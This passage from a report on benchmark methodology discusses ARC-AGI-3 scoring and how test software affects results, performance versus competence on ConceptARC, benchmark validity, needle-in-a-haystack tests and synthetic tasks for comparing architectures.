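CompressARC, a 2025 entry by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, avoids this doubt because it trains a small network from scratch on only the puzzle it is trying to solve. It looks for a short description of that puzzle, much as models must do for sequences in the compression tests. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Since it cannot have practised on similar puzzles, some of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can be solved without practice. The much lower score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that this kind of compression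 works poorly on puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning.

### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Players have to find evidence for the rules by trying things out, rather than from worked examples like those in the grid puzzles.

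People still write the tasks. The Foundation set up its own game studio, which produced 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and use largely different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

The designers also used program length to check that the games differ from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games probably had too much in common. This is a rare attempt to measure whether a rule is new, although the result depends on the programming language and on how good the programs are.

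#### What a score means

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle-ranked person among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A model that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores only 25%, so a low score can mean slow progress as well as failure.

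The Foundation says that people can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, but OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among language models on the private games, with 0.50%. The Foundation took such scores as a measure of the gap between current AI and human intelligence. Within six months, another model scored almost 100%, and part of the difference came from the software used to run the test.

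### The same model with different test software

A language model needs other software, called a *harness*, to play a game. The harness sends the model each new grid, passes the model's action to the game, and determines which of the model's earlier moves and reasoning are included in its input.

After GPT-5.6 Sol got low scores, OpenAI looked at how the Foundation's harness handled memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, including what the model had observed early in the game.

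OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. By the formula above, a model would score 38.3% if it finished every level in about 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline. OpenAI did not publish a score for each change alone, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

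OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation's own tests of a later model are consistent with its result. The Foundation now runs models with two kinds of software. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's system, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long records. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

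Those two figures are each the best of several runs with different amounts of reasoning. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and at "medium" they were 38.6% and 98.4%. More reasoning therefore helped a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its earlier thoughts has to work the game out again at every move, and extra reasoning helps it do so.

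The results that Faisal reports for December show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Claude has the highest score in the standard column, but Gemini's adapter score is higher than Claude's standard score, so comparing scores across columns could give the wrong ranking of the models.

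#### Which score belongs to the model?

The scores in both columns depend on the software as well as the model. The Foundation argues that simple, uniform software makes comparisons fair and keeps out human help. But uniform software is not neutral if some models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning. OpenAI says it trains its models this way and runs them this way in its products. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can find an unfamiliar rule, because the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and adds no information about the games.

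Some harnesses do add such help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues instruct models to write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Their system scored 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In these cases, people supplied part of the method, so the scores reflect the model and harness together. The same is true of MAKER's solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

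Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model to rerun the games on which the system had scored below 80, and kept the better result. More importantly, a system's designers can study the public games in advance. The Foundation has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. This program is a simple baseline in this report's sense, and it shows that a system can score perfectly on the public games without abstraction.

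Adding a special harness, or software around the model, helps on some games but not others. In an early test described in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without such a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at three other games. On a different game it scored 0.0% either way. Since the model's high score shows that it could read the grids and play through the same interface, the report's results suggest that the harness's strategies did not suit every game. The test does not show whether another harness would have worked on the second game.

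So the scores below 1% from early 2026 were poor evidence that language models could not work out unfamiliar rules. Because the private games differ so much from the public ones, the near-perfect scores from later that year are much stronger evidence that some models can, at least with their reasoning intact. Those models may still have practised on other invented games, although the Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard.

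### Performance and competence on ConceptARC

A correct grid can also come from a rule the puzzle's author never thought of. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to reveal. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to three reasoning models by asking them for the rule as well as the grid.

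They used ConceptARC's 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model saw the puzzles once as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour, and once as images. The researchers compared the stated rules with those of ConceptARC's designers and sorted them into three groups:

- *Correct-intended* rules use the concept that the designers had in mind.
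- *Correct-unintended* rules fit all the examples in some other way.
- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples.

For the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the examples.

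The table gives results for models that could also run Python code. The people, who took part in an earlier study, saw only images.

| | Correct grid, numbers | Correct grid, images | Intended rule, images | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27% (numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 27% (numbers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 19% (numbers) |
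| People | – | 73.0% | – | 7% (images) |

When the grids were given as numbers, o3 drew about as many correct grids as people did, but its rules missed the intended concept far more often. Its grids alone would make its reasoning seem more human-like than it was. When the grids were given as images, scoring only the drawn grids would instead understate the models' grasp of the rules. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, often because they misjudged the size of the grid or the position of a shape. Their low scores on images therefore reflect poor vision as well as any weakness in abstraction.

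The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids, either because the rule was missing or because it was unclear. If all of those cases involved unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since such rules were rare among the ones the researchers could classify, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points.

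People also never saw the puzzles as numbers. If they had, they might have used numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues accept this but reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score proves humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that assumption, whatever people would have done.

#### When a rule counts as unintended

In another puzzle, the input is a single row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude gave a correct grid with a much odder rule: find the numbers that occur least often, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These made-up rows show how the two rules can agree and then come apart:

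| Row | Middle number | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 8 3 8 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 1 9 | 1 | 5 |

Claude's rule isn't abstract in the sense used here, because it depends on arbitrary symbols. If the designers renumbered the colours without changing the picture, the rule could give a different answer. The puzzle is ambiguous in the same way as some items in Symbolic Pattern Completion, and its designers relied on solvers to prefer the rule that people find simplest. For a model that receives only numbers, a rule about their order may be as natural as one about position.

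Other cases are harder to classify. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed a cell's colour if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this rule as unintended because it replaces containment with a check of neighbouring cells. But a programmer might well define "outside" by whether an area reaches the edge, and that definition would work on many other grids. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the overall pattern is fairly reliable, but small differences between models are not.

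### Does a stated rule reveal the rule that the model used?

The study's conclusion about competence depends on whether models followed the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's output grid matched its stated rule. When the grids were represented as numbers, they matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude.

This check is of limited use for correct grids, because an unintended rule can produce the same grid as the intended one. A match then doesn't show which rule the model used. For example, a model could have recognised the middle colour and then written a complicated justification for it.

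Wrong grids are more informative than correct ones because the stated rule often predicts a particular mistake. o3 got about 24% of the grids wrong, and fewer than 2% of all its grids failed to match the rule it stated. Even if every mismatch were a wrong grid, roughly nine in ten wrong grids would still match the stated rule. This is good evidence that o3's stated rules were usually related to how it produced its answers, although it doesn't prove this for the correct grids.

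The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 test items three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times for only 54–56% of the items, although the overall proportion of rules in each group stayed stable. A stated rule therefore describes at best one attempt, and a model that states an unintended rule may well be able to find the intended one.

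New test grids would be better evidence of which rule a model used than the model's own account. A designer could keep the examples, add inputs on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers, and see which answer the model gives. Renumbering the colours would distinguish rules like Claude's from the intended ones, and Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models also depend on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly tests whether a model can reuse the rule it inferred from an ARC-AGI-1 task in closely related cases. A generator is well suited to producing such variations, even for puzzles written by hand.

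## Whether scores on synthetic tasks predict performance elsewhere

A model can find the intended rule behind every item in a test and still do badly at other work. Researchers who treat a score as a measure of a general ability, such as abstraction, therefore also need evidence from outside the test.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists have long tested things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test works. *Measuring what Matters* applies these categories to language models. The examples here come from earlier sections or are invented.

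| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Continuing a pattern looks like a test of finding rules. |
| Content | Do the items cover every important part of the ability? | Five templates are a small sample of possible rules. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Commercial models do well on CLadder but score near chance on CounterBench. |
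| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other abilities? | A pattern test that ranks models exactly as a history quiz does may not measure anything specific to patterns. |
| Predictive | Do scores predict performance outside the test? | SeqCoder compressed generated sequences well but almost no real ones. |
| Ecological | Does the test resemble the settings in which people use models? | Few people need a model to continue DYDYDY. |

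### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* reports how often benchmark designers provide such evidence. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models and found 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini then excluded those that clearly did not fit, and 29 experts read the remaining 522. They kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

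| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| At least some tasks are constructed for the test | 40.7% |
| All tasks are constructed for the test | 28.5% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| It compares the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| It compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| It uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

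Among the papers that define the ability, 47.8% use a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued for their design. The percentages are also approximate, since two experts who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

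The researchers make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused material.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

They suggest using generated tasks to keep a benchmark up to date, which helps with the fifth recommendation. A generator can also help with the third. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so scores on them are a poor guide to performance with larger numbers. A generator can sample numbers of any size. But it samples only from the templates its designers wrote, so a million items from five templates cover only five rules.

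### Finding a needle in a long document

Tests of how well models handle long documents provide some of the most direct evidence on prediction, because developers routinely use generated tasks for them. In the best-known task, *needle in a haystack*, a program hides a short statement in a long series of unrelated essays, and the model has to retrieve it. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared such tasks with more realistic ones, including summarising legal documents and novels, answering questions about books, and ranking search results.

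One study ranked 35 models on each task with inputs of 128K tokens, and calculated the rank correlation between each synthetic task and each realistic one. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8. The needle test's correlation never exceeded 0.8 with any realistic category, and the correlations for the average score on RULER, a larger set of generated tasks, stayed below 0.85.

Some of their results show why the needle test was uninformative:

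| Model | Needle test | Answering from retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B both found every needle, although GPT-4o was far better at everything else. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which a test can't distinguish between models that all get the maximum score. Gemini 1.5 Pro found about as few needles as Qwen2-57B, yet it was one of the best models on the other tasks. Its low score may come from some peculiarity in how it responded to this test rather than an inability to find information.

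Harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test were better at predicting performance elsewhere. In one, the program surrounds the needle with similar statements, which spreads the models' scores out between 0% and 100%. The best predictors were questions with passages from Wikipedia. A program places the passage containing the answer among passages that a search system retrieved for the same question but that lack the answer. This uses real text while keeping much of a generator's control over length and position.

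Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks poor predictors of real-world performance but still consider them useful as a basic check. A rank correlation near 0.8 is fairly high, though, and scores on the realistic tasks did not consistently correlate with one another either, which limits how well any single test can predict them all. If two real tasks have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the highest average correlation a test can have with them is √((1 + 0.5) / 2), or about 0.87. A test reaches that average only if its scores correlate perfectly with the models' combined scores on the two tasks.

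*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a needle test and models' mean score on real long-document benchmarks, and 0.94 for a test with distracting material. But a mean is easier to predict than each benchmark separately, and the researchers designed their own version of the needle test. Another synthetic test in the same comparison, OOlong-synth, had a correlation of only 0.17, so whether a program generated the items doesn't determine how well a test predicts performance on real benchmarks.

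### Choosing an architecture

Other researchers use synthetic tasks to compare *architectures*, the designs of networks before training. Transformers need a lot of computation and memory for long texts because they keep every earlier token available. Alternatives such as Mamba and Hyena need less, but training each new design at full size is too expensive. A cheap test that predicts which designs will do well would save most of that expense.

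#### The MAD tasks

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) proposed six tasks for this purpose, known as MAD, in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. Three involve recall. In the simplest, the network sees pairs of symbols, such as a–b and f–g, and must give b when a appears again. In another, the first item in each pair consists of several symbols, and the third adds irrelevant symbols. The remaining tasks are selective copying, memorising a fixed list of pairs, and "compression".

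The last task's name is misleading here because tests with the same name can measure different abilities. In this task, the network must pack a random sequence into the representation of a single token so that a second small network can recover it. The sequence is random, so there is no rule to find.

The researchers trained small networks of 21 architectures on these tasks. They also trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on a large collection of text. They scored the language models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They compared architectures at the same amount of training compute, using the best model size for each.

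Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher average MAD scores had lower perplexity, and the relationship was roughly linear. The same comparison for Mamba included only two designs, so it confirms the direction of the relationship but can't show whether it is linear. Across different families of architecture, the relationship was noisier. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity at all, possibly because all the architectures scored about the same on it.

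The outcome also depended on how the text was encoded. When the language models read individual bytes instead of words and pieces of words, those based on attention did much worse than the alternatives, so a fixed ranking from synthetic tasks can't predict the outcome for both encodings.

#### SelectivBench

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, introduced SelectivBench, which extends the grammar software described earlier. Its four tasks require a network to:

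1. use the preceding symbols to work out which state of the grammar an ambiguous symbol stands for
2. do the same with random noise between the symbols
3. do the same with extra symbols that break the grammar's rules
4. handle longer stretches of noise than it saw in training.

They trained seven architectures with about 10 to 100 million parameters and describe the results as consistent with those of large-scale language tasks, based on a qualitative comparison with published results. In language modelling, Gated DeltaNet is considerably better than the older DeltaNet, and Mamba2 performs about as well as Gated DeltaNet. On the third task, the largest Gated DeltaNet scored 57%, the largest DeltaNet 35% and the largest Mamba2 64%.

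The gain over DeltaNet matches the published results, but the 7-point gap between Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet matches less well. On the second task, Gated DeltaNet was ahead instead, with 76% against 67%, although the Mamba2 network was smaller there. Across all seven architectures, the rank correlation between the second and third tasks is only 0.5. With so few architectures and several tasks to choose from, the scores on one task could easily resemble the published results by chance. A stronger test would be to choose the task first and then use it to predict the ranking of architectures nobody has yet trained at scale.

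#### The Princeton suite

A Princeton senior thesis, *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), presents 28 synthetic tasks that test retrieval, aggregation and combinations of the two. The tasks take less than an hour on one graphics processor. The thesis reports that the resulting model rankings correlate with language-modelling loss.

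In *Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures*, Ghods, Kalidoss and Hazan report how accuracy on a set of tasks, including recall, copying and *parity* (deciding whether a count is odd or even), correlates with training loss. On four held-out architectures with 150 million parameters each, the rank correlation was −0.80 and the ordinary correlation was −0.97. The values are negative because a lower loss is better.

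Four architectures are too few to make these figures persuasive. Of the 24 ways to order four items, 4 would give a rank correlation of −0.80 or stronger, so a test with no predictive value would do this well one time in six. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval for the ordinary correlation of about −0.13 to almost −1. The researchers also trained two of the architectures with a billion parameters and found the same order, which would happen by chance half the time. The result is a promising start, and they report that it does not depend on any one family of tasks.

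| Study | Synthetic tasks | Outcome | Agreement | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | Needle tests, RULER | Realistic long-document tasks | Average rank correlation of at most 0.8 | 35 finished models |
| Poli and colleagues | Six MAD tasks | Perplexity | Close to linear among versions of Hyena, noisier between families | 21 small architectures, with over 500 language models for the outcome |
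| Bouhadjar and colleagues | Four grammar tasks | Published language results | Similar patterns, described in words | Seven architectures |
| Ghods and colleagues | Recall, copying, parity and others | Training loss | −0.80 (rank), −0.97 (ordinary) | Four architectures |

### Why the results differ

The architecture studies seem to support synthetic tasks more than HELMET does, but they address an easier question. Poli and colleagues train every small network on the tasks themselves, under similar conditions, so differences in score come mainly from the design. Finished models also differ in their training text, later fine-tuning and handling of instructions. Their developers may have used needle tests to guide training, since most report results on synthetic tasks of this kind. If they kept adjusting a model until it passed, a perfect score would no longer distinguish it from its competitors.

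The outcomes being predicted also differ. Perplexity averages over all the words in a large body of text, and recalling or copying earlier text helps with many of them, so it is unsurprising that recall tasks predict perplexity. Summarising a novel or citing the right source also requires other abilities.

A model can have low perplexity and still fail at recall. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes models with 340 million parameters that combine attention with layers that need less computation. The placement of the attention layers determined whether a model could recall information, but it hardly changed scores on standard language-modelling tests. A recall task would have detected this real difference between the models without predicting their scores on those tests.

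#### Size and general ability

Some correlations arise only because larger models are better at most things. Suppose that size has a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a synthetic task and 0.9 with scores on a real one. Even if the two tasks have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If researchers observe 0.75, the part that size doesn't explain is

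(0.75 − 0.72) / √((1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>)(1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>)) ≈ 0.11

The same problem affected the Dyck-language check of Symbolic Pattern Completion. Architecture studies largely avoid it by comparing networks of equal size or training compute. HELMET does not, but there the problem strengthens the conclusion, because differences in general ability should have raised the correlations between synthetic and realistic tasks, which were still at or below 0.8 on average.

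General ability also makes it hard to tell what a benchmark measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that produced usable rankings. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks often matched those from knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched one another. A new pattern test that correlates with a well-known reasoning benchmark could therefore be measuring knowledge or general ability instead of reasoning. The study did not remove the effect of general ability, which may account for much of this overlap.

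BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings, about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two pattern tests might therefore agree because both require short, exact answers rather than because both measure abstraction.

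### The case for unrealistic tasks

A synthetic task can be useful without resembling real work because it can show which ability a model lacks, whereas a low score on a realistic task has many possible causes. Audiologists play single tones through headphones for the same reason, since following a conversation also depends on vocabulary, attention and guesswork.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger version of this case. It reports that models trained on ordinary web text barely learned to combine two facts and still had close to random reasoning scores at 8 billion parameters. Comparing such models on a realistic reasoning benchmark reveals little about their architectures, because none of them has the skill the benchmark is meant to test. When training includes many examples of that skill, differences between architectures appear in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.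 An earlier part of the same project, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports gaps as large as 90% versus 5%.

A weak correlation between synthetic tasks and existing benchmarks may reflect flaws in the benchmarks when models score near chance on the realistic tasks. That explanation does not fit HELMET, where the realistic tasks separated the models better than the needle test did. The synthetic experiments also measure how readily an architecture learns a skill from plentiful examples, and it may learn the skill less readily from ordinary text, where examples are rare. The 2025 study suggests that synthetic tasks may become better predictors as developers improve their training data, but this has not been tested.

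#### Showing that a task isolates one ability

The defence depends on the task isolating the ability, and a task can look simple without doing so. The dispute over letter-string analogies, for example, is largely about counting, even though they look like a pure test of analogy. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that stored text, learned associations and a search through intermediate steps can all produce the same correct answer.

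Designers can check whether a task isolates the intended ability by testing the other skills it requires. *Measuring what Matters* recommends separately testing skills such as following a strict answer format, and checking whether errors come from them. Designers can also check whether tasks meant to measure the same ability rank models similarly. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the small tasks used in architecture research, sorts them into groups such as recall, sequence manipulation and state tracking, and provides a common evaluation method. If the groups correspond to separate abilities, results should agree more within a group than between groups.

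A generator makes it easy to test whether scores reflect an ability or the question format. Designers could write rule-finding items and counting items, and present each set as both free-answer and multiple-choice questions. If the rule-finding items measure a distinct ability, the rankings of similarly sized models should agree more between the two rule-finding tests than between a rule-finding test and a counting test in the same format. If the rankings agree more between tests that share a format, the scores depend too much on the format.
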